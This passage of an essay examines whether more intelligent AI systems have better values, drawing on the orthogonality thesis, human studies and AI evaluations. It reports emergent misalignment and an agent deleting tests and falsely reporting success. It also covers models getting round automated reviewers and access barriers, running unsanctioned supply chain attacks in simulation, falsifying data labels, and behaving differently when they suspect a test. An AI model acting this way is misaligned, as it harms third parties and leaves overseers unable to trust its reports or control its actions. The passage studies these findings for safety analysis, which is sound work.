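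If this is right, reflection will change some people much more than others, because intelligence can help people work out what follows from their concern for others only if they have some to begin with. Marta already gives the farm workers' suffering substantial weight, so thinking harder about her work may lead her to stop. Jonas can think about his life for as long as he likes, but very little of what he wants would count in the workers' favour.

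### Armstrong's list of impossibilities

Dung mostly answers objections to the orthogonality thesis, while Armstrong argues for it directly, excluding a few kinds of goal. He begins with AIXI, a theoretical design for an agent that is as good as possible at collecting whatever reward its designer chooses. AIXI requires more computation than any real machine could perform, but one can imagine an agent like it designing a smaller agent that could exist and would pursue the same goal. If it could succeed, then the smaller agent is possible.

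Armstrong then lists what a critic of the thesis has to believe. Take as an example the goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach. If no highly intelligent agent could have this as its final goal, then:

1. No efficient algorithm with this goal could exist in the real world.
2. A being with unlimited intelligence and resources that wanted the sand counted would fail if it tried to design one.
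3. A human society that badly wanted to design one would fail, even with a million years and enormous resources.
4. A rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve the goal itself.
5. No alien society could do so either.
6. No programme of rewards and punishments could train an intelligent agent to pursue the goal.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce such an agent.

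Armstrong says the other claims all follow from the first, and that he lists them to show how strong it is. He finds the fourth especially implausible given what we know about human nature, since people can organise themselves to count sand if somebody pays them enough or threatens them.

People who count sand at gunpoint do it only to survive. A critic could therefore accept that intelligent people can serve any goal but still deny that they could hold it as a final goal. Armstrong answers by imagining the gunman and the counter as parts of a single program, in which one part checks whether the counting is going well and punishes the other if it is not. The whole program then behaves like an intelligent agent whose goal is counting sand. It may not really be a single agent, but it would be just as dangerous.

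Armstrong also argues from an imaginary Oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of any given action. Anyone with a bad goal could ask it about each available plan and choose the most effective one. Together, the person and the Oracle would pursue that goal with superhuman skill. To rule this out, a critic has to claim that nobody could build such an Oracle, or that it could never be put to bad use. A callous minister with a brilliant and truthful adviser forms much the same combination.

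Armstrong leaves moral realism aside because he thinks evidence cannot currently settle the dispute over it. A critic could therefore hold that any agent that truly understood ethics would abandon a bad goal. But the critic would have to explain why even a designer who knew about this effect, wanted an immoral machine and used every available trick could not prevent it. This makes it very hard to believe that understanding ethics would lead minds in general to abandon bad goals without exception, though it does not refute the claim.

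The argument does not settle what people will build. Armstrong says his arguments make the thesis more likely for agents people could build, but do not prove it. Developers use particular methods and try to give their systems a narrow range of goals, and they may not succeed. For them, he treats the thesis mainly as a warning that intelligence alone will not produce good goals.

Häggström, crediting comments from Armstrong, describes a position between the orthogonality thesis and the Moral Realism Tall Order. An agent's goals might shift as it reflects, until they settle. If the orthogonality thesis is right, they could settle almost anywhere, whereas the Tall Order implies that they would always settle on the one true morality. In the middle position, there might be a limited number of stable goals, some good and some bad, and developers would have to start the agent close enough to a good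 one.

Dung finds some support for the thesis in reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding certain results. They can reward almost anything they can measure, and the system becomes good at obtaining the reward even if the rewarded result is pointless. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether developers can choose what to reward as freely when they train a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

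### Whether education improves people's goals

Under Aaronson's "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", intelligence and good goals only tend to go together. Statisticians can turn a correlation into an angle by treating each trait as an arrow whose coordinates are each person's difference from the average. The correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. A correlation of 0.2, about the Swedish figure for intelligence and charitable giving, gives an angle of 78 degrees, and one of 0.5 would give 60 degrees. Aaronson gives no number, but "pretty large" fairly describes the angle in the Swedish data.

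Aaronson bases the claim partly on education. He argues that if intelligence and goals were unrelated in practice, nobody could regard knowledge as a means of moral improvement. Education would help people with good goals and make people with bad goals more dangerous. He accepts that the world would have been better if A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who helped spread nuclear weapons technology, had never learned how to build the weapons. But he thinks that, on the whole, education has also improved people's goals by widening the range of people they care about, and that it led to the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women.

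But education could improve what people do without changing their final goals. A factory owner who dislikes hurting people will probably buy masks if he learns that the dust in his workshop destroys lungs. He now foresees more harm, so H has risen, but he gives each injury the same weight as before. A second owner, who gives his workers no weight, could learn the same fact and use it only to prepare his legal defence. Knowledge can therefore improve most people's conduct, because most people have some concern for others, even if it does not create concern in those who have none.

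Educated people have sometimes known that a practice was wrong and continued it anyway. Thomas Jefferson was one of the most learned men in America and condemned slavery in writing, yet he owned more than 600 people over his lifetime. The Quakers of Philadelphia added a penalty to moral argument in 1776, when their yearly meeting resolved to expel members who refused to free their slaves. Even a Quaker slaveholder unmoved by arguments about natural rights then risked losing his place in the community.

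Aristotle would have expected this. He held that people become just by doing just acts, and that arguments about ethics work only on listeners whose habits have prepared them. On this view, lessons may do less to improve people than the way schools make children take turns, put them among classmates unlike themselves and give them adults to imitate.

The studies of ethics professors partly support this view. Ethicists and other professors have had similarly long educations and work among similar colleagues, but ethicists have studied far more moral philosophy. If moral philosophy improved the people who studied it, ethicists should behave better than other professors, and they hardly do. However, moral learning may help a great deal at first, and all professors may already have had that benefit, in which case comparing them with each other would not reveal it.

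Teaching can change behaviour, at least for a while. In 2020 Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer reported an experiment in which they assigned 1,332 university students to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Receipts from campus restaurants showed that the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the group that discussed meat, and stayed at 52 per cent in the other group. The students had read a philosophical article, could watch a video, and had discussed the subject with a teaching assistant and their classmates. The experiment was not designed to show whether the change came from the argument, the video or the influence of the group.

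The answer matters for Aaronson's thesis because it determines which able people would share in the improvement. If knowledge improves people's goals, a brilliant person who reads widely should benefit more than most. If upbringing and company matter more, ability and concern for others go together partly because the same homes and schools tend to encourage both. A prodigy who learned mathematics alone from books could then gain the ability without much of the concern that usually accompanies it. The Swedish comparison of twins partly fits this second explanation, since shared background explained about half of the link between intelligence and public-spirited behaviour.

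## What carries over from human experts to AI systems

### What people expect of an intelligent machine

People tend to expect a more intelligent machine to be a more moral one. In *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) tested this across nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants, mostly British. In one study, participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, whose intelligence experts had found to be extremely high or very low. They rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected Tom or OmegaAI to be, on scales from 1 to 7.

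Both Tom and OmegaAI got higher morality ratings when described as intelligent. In another study, participants rated an agent of very low intelligence, then rated it again after reading that a breakthrough had made it far more intelligent. They read nothing about any change in its values. Tom's average morality rating rose by about 0.2 points and OmegaAI's by about 1.1.

Someone who calls a machine moral may mean only that it knows what people consider wrong. Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about moral competence and moral motivation. They measured moral motivation as concern for avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as instrumental rationality, the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent has.

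Participants still expected more intelligent agents to be more competent and more motivated. When they compared agents of high and low intelligence, the difference in intelligence accounted for 50 per cent of the variation in competence ratings and 16 per cent of the variation in motivation ratings, after allowing for other factors. When a single agent became more intelligent, its competence rating rose by about 2.5 points, whether it was Tom or OmegaAI. The standardised effect on motivation was 1.07 for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom, on a scale where researchers usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. But the other two studies that measured motivation separately found no such gap between human and machine, so the gap may not be reliable.

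Greater intelligence made participants trust the AI more in all five main studies, but it did not reliably make the AI seem less dangerous.

| Study | What participants read about | Perceived morality of the AI | Perceived danger of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | High or low intelligence | Higher with intelligence | No effect |
| 1b | A sudden rise in intelligence | Rose | Did not fall |
| 2a | High or low skill at achieving goals | Higher competence and motivation | No effect |
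| 2b | A sudden rise in that skill | Both rose | Fell slightly (−0.17) |
| 3 | A sudden rise in that skill, with direct questions about its effects | Participants expected both to rise | Participants expected it to rise (0.46) |

Myers and Everett suggest that intelligence makes a machine seem both more capable of harm and less inclined to cause it. In their last study, participants who expected a larger rise in moral motivation also expected a larger rise in trustworthiness and less danger.

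Participants rated imaginary agents, and asking about morality straight after describing a leap in intelligence may itself suggest that the two are connected. Some participants may have assumed that OmegaAI's builders had made it behave well. People also do not make the same inference about every kind of intelligence. Myers and Everett cite earlier research in which participants judged humans less moral if they had gained superhuman intelligence through brain technology.

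### From able people to able machines

The expectation can be defended with an argument from people to machines:

1. Abler people are, on average, somewhat more considerate.
2. Whatever causes this link in people is also present in AI systems.
3. Abler AI systems will therefore be more considerate.

The first premise has modest support, since intelligence and giving to charity appear to correlate at about 0.2 in the Swedish records. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, because a correlation need not hold where its cause is missing. For example, shoe size predicts reading ability among children, because older children have bigger feet and have had more schooling, but it predicts almost nothing about reading ability among adults.

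Shared background explained about half of the Swedish link, and AI has a rough equivalent. A company that can afford to build a very capable model can usually also afford to train it to behave well. Myers and Everett think this deliberate training largely explains why more capable models currently tend to agree better with human moral judgements. If so, someone who credits intelligence would be right about these models for the wrong reason, and would misjudge an equally capable model released without that training.

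The rest of the argument depends on what makes people care about others. Likely sources include inherited social emotions, upbringing, dependence on other people and accountability.

AI systems have not inherited any social emotions. *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, traces friendship to our ancestors' need for allies in a tribe. Friendship, romantic love and love of family then blurred into a general kindness. A companion page, *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, compares AI systems with submarines, which move through water without really swimming. A machine could likewise solve the problems that kindness solved for our ancestors without being kind. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares adds that minds could learn to trust one another by adopting some of their partners'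 goals, but the details could differ so much from the human case that the result would not be nice in any relevant sense.

This is a good reason not to expect every intelligent mind to be kind, but a weaker reason to expect no kindness from a machine that learns from people, because it could learn kindness from them even though it didn't inherit it.

An AI system's nearest substitutes for an upbringing are human text and deliberate training. Developers first train a language model to predict how billions of human texts continue, then adjust it by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that models absorb human values along with human knowledge. Rewarding good answers is also more like the habit-forming that Aristotle recommended than a lecture on ethics is.

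The human texts used to train AI systems show the whole range of human character. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, an online discussion, reports AI researcher Paul Christiano's view that AI will quite plausibly be at least somewhat nice, much as people are somewhat nice to animals. One participant replied that people range from Buddha to Stalin, and that a system trained to imitate them could behave like either under the right conditions. Children also encounter many kinds of people, but their upbringing normally gives them one fairly stable character. Developers try to do the same for a model by rewarding some behaviors and not others, so how considerate it is depends heavily on what they reward and how well the training holds in new situations.

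Dependence on others carries over only weakly to AI systems. A person who treats everyone badly may end up without friends, customers or help when he is ill. An AI system also depends on people, to supply electricity and repair hardware, but Heylighen points out that this dependence plays no part in the system's decisions. If the power fails, the model stops, and it does nothing to prevent this.

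Accountability carries over only in part. A company can retrain a model that behaves badly, and Heylighen thinks that close monitoring makes models easier to correct than people. But developers normally freeze a model's internal settings after training, so a user who scolds it changes only the text of that conversation. The prospect of retraining could restrain a system only if retraining would frustrate one of its goals. Such a system would also have a reason to hide its misconduct, as a dishonest employee does.

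### Human vices a machine may lack

Human ancestry is also a source of greed and ambition. Heylighen argues that people compete for wealth, power and status because natural selection favours organisms that acquire resources and keep rivals from taking them. Developers and users instead select AI systems for usefulness. He therefore expects models to be too eager to please, and sees no reason why they would want to rule anyone. They may still do harm, for example by encouraging a user's delusions.

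Some of the reasons that led scientists to disregard other people would not apply to an AI system with no ambitions or financial interests. Von Braun had wanted to travel into space since his teens, and Midgley expected his additive to capture a fifth of the petrol market. People may therefore be wrong to fear a machine just because a human with the same abilities would be dangerous. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on AI and natural selection, makes a similar point about aliens, which might well want to dominate us because they, like humans, would have evolved.

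Competition might still produce selfish machines. The forum post *The selfish machine* describes a scenario from Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, in which companies and armies compete by deploying AI systems. If the systems that gain influence and resist restrictions spread, selection could favour selfishness. How likely this is depends on what the competitors select for. A company that loses customers whenever its model is ruthless has a reason to select against ruthlessness, while an army might have a reason to select for it.

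Even without greed, a system would need a reason to hold back when harming someone would help it complete its task. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad writes that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He uses the example to argue that having a use for power does not mean that an agent will seize it. But his scruples are what stop him in this example, so a machine that lacked both greed and scruples could still harm people to complete an assigned task.

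Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* reports that researchers at the University of Southern California suggest AI may need a sense of its own vulnerability to behave well. People who know what it is like to be hurt may find it easier to sympathise. But if Heylighen is right, a system with its own survival to protect would also gain a motive for selfishness that current models lack. The researchers would need a way to make a machine sympathise with vulnerable others without making it put its own safety first.

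### Chess and protein programs

A program can have superhuman skill in one narrow domain and nothing else. A modern chess program can beat any human player. It takes in the position, estimates how well possible moves will turn out, and returns one of them. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, which nobody could do reliably by hand.

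Neither program has any concern for how its work affects people. AlphaFold processes a protein sequence the same way whether a researcher will use the predicted shape to design a vaccine or to study a poison. Making it more accurate would not change this, because it is trained to predict shapes accurately and outputs only those predictions. Both programs are therefore counterexamples to the claim that high enough ability in a narrow domain ensures concern for consequences, if that claim covers machines.

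These systems are not examples of indifference, however. Like the chess program, AlphaFold cannot disregard harm to people, because nobody could give it a report of casualties in a form it could use. The tenfold test does not apply either, because nobody could tell AlphaFold that the harm had increased.

Calling AlphaFold indifferent would also distract from the people who use it. A chemist who gives it the sequence of a toxin can find out what the toxin does, and may or may not care about the consequences. Like a very good microscope, the program is dangerous only because of what people might do with it. This changes once a system can understand the purpose of the work and choose some of the steps itself.

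### What wider knowledge adds

A language model that has learned from toxicology papers can describe what a pesticide does to farm workers, and can predict that harm or work it out when asked. Its training texts are also full of people praising, blaming and excusing one another, which gives it material for learning moral competence. It can predict that most people would condemn Jonas, the fictional pesticide chemist, and explain why.

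None of this determines how much weight the system gives to harm when it acts. Both hypothetical factory owners learned about the dust, but one bought masks and the other only prepared his legal defence. Likewise, if a system gives no weight to people, wider knowledge only changes it from ignorant to indifferent.

In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) uses the term "intelligence-completeness thesis" for the view that greater intelligence is enough to make an agent take account of distant consequences, other people and irreversible losses, because these can affect its chances of achieving any goal. Chang rejects the thesis but accepts that smarter systems handle such things better on average.

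The reason he describes applies only to people who can help or hinder the agent. A machine whose only goal is profit will count poisoned farm workers' injuries as a cost if they can sue the company. If they have no lawyer and nobody hears of their illness, a more accurate machine will leave them out of the calculation more confidently. Chang's own reply is less convincing where he appeals to the orthogonality thesis, since anyone who believes intelligence is enough would reject that thesis too.

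Chang also gives a stylised example of an AI agent told to clean up a software project. It deletes the tests that would have revealed faults in the code, removes inconvenient files and reports success. An agent able to do this could easily work out that other programmers relied on the tests. The example shows that a system can have the relevant knowledge without using it to decide what to do, though it doesn't show how often real systems behave like this.

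A system that reliably foresees harm to people and changes its plans to avoid it gives that harm weight, so it can meet the definition of concern without having feelings. Heylighen thinks that current models have acquired preferences but no feelings. Myers and Everett similarly warn that training produces behaviour that people approve of, and that the evidence may not justify crediting a model with real care for human welfare. The difference between approved behaviour and real care matters in practice if the good behaviour depends on something in the training situation that later disappears.

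### Whether general intelligence already contains values

Heylighen objects to separating intelligence from values at all. An agent that tried to examine every possible course of action would never finish. A chess game with about 30 available moves at each of 60 turns has 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences, and the real world has no fixed list of moves. Researchers call this the frame problem. Animals avoid it because evolved signals such as pain, taste and fear direct their attention to what matters for survival. Heylighen therefore calls evolved intelligence "inherently value-laden".

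Heylighen thinks that language models avoid the same problem by learning from human texts which continuations are plausible. If a user asks for an efficient paperclip factory, a model may suggest new materials, but it won't suggest human flesh, because hardly anything in its training makes that plausible. A machine that pursued only paperclips would lack this guidance and have to search an impossible number of options, so he concludes that it would be less intelligent, even at making paperclips.

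He is probably right that an intelligent agent needs some way of telling what is relevant, but this need not include concern for other people's welfare. In one of his own examples, a bat's echolocation distinguishes insects to catch from obstacles to avoid. The bat's perception depends heavily on values, but the insect counts only as food. Chess programs likewise use estimates of what helps them win, so they don't have to examine every sequence of moves. A single goal may be a poor guide in a more complicated world, but a system could have many goals and still give people little weight.

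Heylighen's argument about human texts is stronger, because it concerns values that people hold. It explains why a language model will usually avoid monstrous suggestions without being told to. But people have also written propaganda and detailed accounts of fraud, and Heylighen wants developers to add guardrails against requests for bomb-making instructions. He also imagines a model that tries to save a user's job by finding material to blackmail the boss. If good values came with knowledge as dependably as he suggests, these guardrails would be less necessary.

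The influence of human texts may also weaken as systems learn in other ways. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines sealing AI systems in a box where they make discoveries for the equivalent of centuries. He argues that they would have to select new ideas and plans by their results, which would gradually dilute what they had learned from people. Byrnes is worried about far more capable future systems, so the good behavior of today's language models doesn't refute his argument. But his thought experiment doesn't rule out that developers could keep rewarding consideration for people as the systems learned.

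Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, argue from experimental results that general ability brings good sense. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, they used a language model to recall decisions by robots and AI systems in 824 films, novels and other works, and to invent alternatives. They then asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro whether each possible decision in 51 of the resulting questions was desirable, and compared its answers with those of three people, counting only the 189 decisions on which all three agreed.

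The model agreed with the people 79.4 per cent of the time, while the fictional machines had made the choice people approved of in only 21.2 per cent of cases. Agreement reached 95.8 per cent with a short set of written rules adapted from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Sermanet and colleagues infer that approaching general intelligence "naturally yields common sense", unlike a narrow skill such as chess. They argue that a machine that misunderstood a request for paperclips so badly would be unlikely to have broad power.

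This is a good objection to stories in which a brilliant machine fails to grasp what people meant. Someone who can plan a factory can usually tell that its owner does not want to be used as raw material. But a machine may understand exactly what people want and still give it little weight, and judging answers on a list tests only understanding. The experiment also can't show that generality caused the good answers, because the researchers did not compare the model with an equally general one that had learned from different texts or had no safety training.

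In a second version of the test, the researchers told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad. Its agreement with the human raters fell from 79.4 to 23.3 per cent, far below the roughly 52 per cent expected from random answers. Exactly reversing its original judgements would have given 20.6 per cent. The instruction therefore seems to have reversed the model's judgements while leaving its moral competence almost intact.

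The model may have been following the rules of an exercise, as a kind person might when playing the villain in a game. There were no victims to harm, so the low score does not reveal a hidden indifference. With 128 rules, agreement under the same hostile instruction rose to 92.3 per cent. The same model, with the same general knowledge, could give mostly good or mostly bad answers depending on its instructions, so general knowledge does not explain the good answers well.

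### Whether wrong goals become rarer

Developers sometimes reward a system for one thing and find it has learned to pursue another. In one experiment, an agent learned to open chests with keys and also acquired the goal of collecting keys. When researchers put it in a place with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad argues that such errors become rarer and smaller as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments, much as they do in people. This case for optimism does not assume that good values are part of intelligence.

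A simple calculation suggests that more varied training makes a wrong goal less likely to survive. Suppose that wanting keys and wanting chests lead to the same behaviour in 90 per cent of environments, and that training would correct the wrong goal wherever the behaviour differs. The chance that the wrong goal remains uncorrected is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35 per cent, after 10 independently chosen environments, and about 0.5 per cent after 50. A model trained on text from nearly every field of human knowledge is exposed to far more variety than an agent in a game.

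But the calculation depends on environments in which the two goals lead to different behaviour. If someone was always watching during training, a system that values people only while they are watching would behave well in every exercise, and more exercises of the same kind would not expose it. A more capable system might also recognise that it was in training and behave well for that reason. Thorstad acknowledges that dangerous goals could be hard to detect and that a system might have an incentive to hide them, but thinks those who predict catastrophe still have to show that errors will become severe enough to cause one.

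He also offers a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o as evidence that capable systems resist badly specified goals. He asked it to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and said its purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering. It also rejected collecting keys without opening chests.

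These answers show that the model could recognise a bad interpretation of a goal, which the agent in the chest game could not. They are weaker evidence of what it would do if it ran laboratories and its developers had rewarded it for fast results. Thorstad can fairly reply that the known cases of wrong goals fall far short of catastrophe, and that many come from very simple systems. To find out whether greater capability makes such errors rarer, researchers have to give models of differing capability tasks that harming someone would help them complete, and compare what they do.

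## Whether more capable AI systems have behaved better

Stronger AI models match people's moral judgements more closely than weaker ones do, and they behave better in most tests. How models behave when their actions affect real people is much harder to compare, because serious incidents are few and weaker models have seldom had the same opportunities to cause one.

### Which life to save

The Moral Machine was an online experiment that collected 40 million choices from people around the world about what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid a fatal crash. For example, the car could swerve and kill one passenger, or go straight and kill two pedestrians. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 language model configurations on up to 10,000 such dilemmas each. The configurations ranged from 0.27 billion to about a trillion parameters,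 the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

The dilemmas varied nine factors, such as the age, number and social status of the possible victims. Takemoto measured how much each factor changed a model's choices. If a model spares a group of pets 20 per cent of the time and an otherwise identical group of humans 80 per cent of the time, the effect of species is 0.6, which is about the figure for people. The model's distance from people, D, combines the gaps on all nine factors, where m is the model's effect and h the human one:

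D = √((m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²).

Larger models were closer to people. The distance, D, fell in proportion to size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times larger was about 21 per cent closer, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were closer still, especially among small models.

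Being closer to people on this measure does not always mean having better morals. The human participants tended to spare fit people over overweight ones and high-status people over low-status ones. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), an earlier comparison of 52 models, found that Claude 3 Opus and two other Claude models tended to do the opposite in both cases. Someone who thinks neither fitness nor status should matter would object to both sets of preferences, but a model that ignored these factors would also be scored as further from people. GPT-4 was marked down for almost always saving the larger group, which people did less consistently.

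In the earlier study, updates did not consistently bring models closer to human preferences. Claude Sonnet moved closer after an update, but Claude Haiku moved further away after its own.

The improvement with size here is in moral competence, since a model can predict which victim most people would spare without caring about either. Its answer has no consequences for the model, and nobody gets hurt. Safety training also makes it hard to attribute the improvement to ability. Takemoto mostly chose models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, because untrained ones often give unreliable answers. The larger models probably also had more careful training.

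Takemoto accounted for each model's family and release date, but neither measures how much safety training a model received. Comparisons within a family help somewhat, because a company probably trains its small and large models in similar ways. They mostly showed the same trend, although each family supplied only 8 to 19 models. A cleaner test would compare models of many sizes, each with and without the same safety training, but Takemoto considers controlled experiments impractical at the scale of today's models.

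### Cooperation and consistency

Better reasoning can make a model less generous. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Li and Shirado had models play games in which a player must give something up to cooperate, and found that models that reason step by step cooperated less than models that answer directly.

A simple public goods game shows why. Four players each have 100 points, and whatever they put into a common pot is doubled and shared equally. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 200 points. But a player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back from that contribution, whatever the others do, so a selfish player who works this out will keep the points. Careful reasoning leads to this choice only if the player's goal is to maximise its own score. A model may treat a game with points as a puzzle about maximising them, so its choice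 does not show how it would treat people who could be hurt.

Tests with dangerous requests produced the opposite pattern. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning model, o3, better aligned than Anthropic's own models. OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed little resistance to requests for help with terrorist attacks and bioweapons. The two results are compatible because companies train models to refuse such requests and have less reason to train them to share points with strangers.

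In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues examined whether models have stable preferences. They gave models many choices between outcomes and checked whether a single utility function, which assigns each outcome a value, could account for the answers. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A fails this check, because no set of values fits all three preferences. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which uses the same method, cites their main finding that larger models' choices fit such a function more closely.

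A model with more consistent preferences is not necessarily kinder. Bostrom's imaginary machine whose only goal is to count sand would be perfectly consistent. A weak model might give harm a high weight in one question and almost none in the next, while a stronger model's weight is more consistent but could be either high or low. The values developers instil therefore matter more as models become more capable, because a capable model is more likely to apply them everywhere.

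### What one bad lesson can do

Training a model in a narrow skill can change its conduct in unrelated areas. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model then sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to questions outside programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear in the same way when the training requests gave an innocent reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on computer security.

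That comparison suggests that learning to write insecure code did not in itself cause the damage, since both versions learned to do it. The examples differed in what they implied about the writer, who was deceiving a customer in one case and helping a teacher in the other. A model trained on a great deal of text about people may learn to act like someone who deceives customers more easily than it learns one isolated habit.

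Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why emergent misalignment affects a broad range of a model's answers, but some more than others. They varied the learning schedule to look for a way to teach the narrow task equally well with less harm to the model's general conduct, but found no strong one. They could also use the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which answers would go wrong. The damage therefore seems to depend on what the model had already learned as well as on the narrow training.

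These experiments cast some doubt on the idea that skill and disposition are separate parts of a machine. The orthogonality thesis leaves open whether training one will change the other, and in current language models it evidently can. This could help developers if training a model to be honest affects its other behavior as widely as training it to deceive does.

It counts against the guarantee claim, however. If good conduct came from general ability, brief training in bad programming should not have undone it, because the training removed little of what the model knew.

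### Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with Astra on 3 September, contains the most detailed comparison of a weaker and a stronger model. OpenAI ran the same tests on Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without most of the safeguards used in the released products.

| What the model did | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
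| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused harm such as an unauthorised payment or data leak in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Received a serious misconduct flag in simulated coding work at OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra did better in every row, and OpenAI built the tests for the first two rows only after it had finished training the model, so Astra is unlikely to have just memorised the right responses. But OpenAI had also changed its training, including the choice of texts and the way it graded the model's work, and it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions. The table therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from greater ability.

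In OpenAI's figures, conduct did not improve steadily with ability within the GPT-5.6 generation. Luna, Terra and Sol, all from that generation, probably had similar safety training. They scored 55.7, 57.7 and 60.5 on a test of medical knowledge for clinicians, a rough measure of ability, and caused harm in 19.7, 13.5 and 18.8 per cent of cases in the office simulation. Astra scored 64.7 on the medical test, about four points more than Sol, but its rate of harm was more than four fifths lower. Three models are too few to settle the matter, but better training explains this pattern more easily than greater ability does.

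### Whether the tests can be trusted

OpenAI judged misconduct in the coding simulation largely from the models' written reasoning (chain of thought). It also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour there, so some of the drop in flags, from 73 for Sol to 34 for Astra in 54,218 tasks, could reflect worse detection. If the monitor caught 90 per cent of Sol's serious misconduct but only 60 per cent of Astra's, the true totals would be about 81 and 57, a fall of 30 per cent instead of 53. Worse detection could explain the whole drop only if the monitor caught Astra's misconduct less than half as reliably as Sol's.

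Models can also behave well because they have noticed that they are being tested. In the coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6 per cent of cases and Sol's in 2.8 per cent. When OpenAI excluded the cases in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

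Apollo Research, an outside organisation that looks for deception in AI models, had three days to test Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. In about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning effort, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that such low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

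One of Apollo's results resembles the tenfold test. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained what harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. At its earlier rate, about 34 of those runs would have contained false labels, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Explaining the harm evidently changed what the model did. A system that was indifferent to the harm would have had no reason to change, unless it took the explanation as a sign of what the testers wanted to see.

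### Unrequested attacks in simulation

Astra behaved worse than Sol in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI gave the models difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet and everyone on it, so no real person was at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2 per cent of runs. Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

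The completion rate is the share of runs with an attempted attack multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed, so a model can complete more attacks by trying more often or by failing less often. If both models had attempted an attack in 40 per cent of runs, they would have had the same propensity to attack, but Astra would have succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts and Sol in 16 per cent. If both had succeeded in 80 per cent of their attempts, Astra would have tried in 36.5 per cent of runs and Sol in 7.9 per cent. The published completion rates are consistent with either explanation, and the reports do not give the attempt rates needed to distinguish them.

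Astra is a more capable attacker than Sol. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges set by the security company Irregular, while Sol solved 34. If Astra's attacks in the AISI simulation were also about 2.5 times as likely to succeed, it would still have to attempt them about 1.8 times as often as Sol to produce the observed gap. This estimate is very rough, because success against simulated targets depends on what the simulating models allow. But AISI also found that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the older models, and some of these, such as creating a false identity, take little skill. Part of the gap is therefore probably due to Astra being more willing to attempt attacks.

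In AISI results that OpenAI published earlier that month, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra's ability was the same in both cases, so the difference is good evidence about its willingness. The harm to the simulated developers was also the same, so Astra seems to have responded much more strongly to a lack of permission than to the prospect of harming someone.

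Astra's requests for permission fit this reading. It often asked before acting, which neither older model did, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A person who behaved this way would resemble Fritz Sander, the oven engineer who appealed to duty, more than someone who never noticed a moral question.

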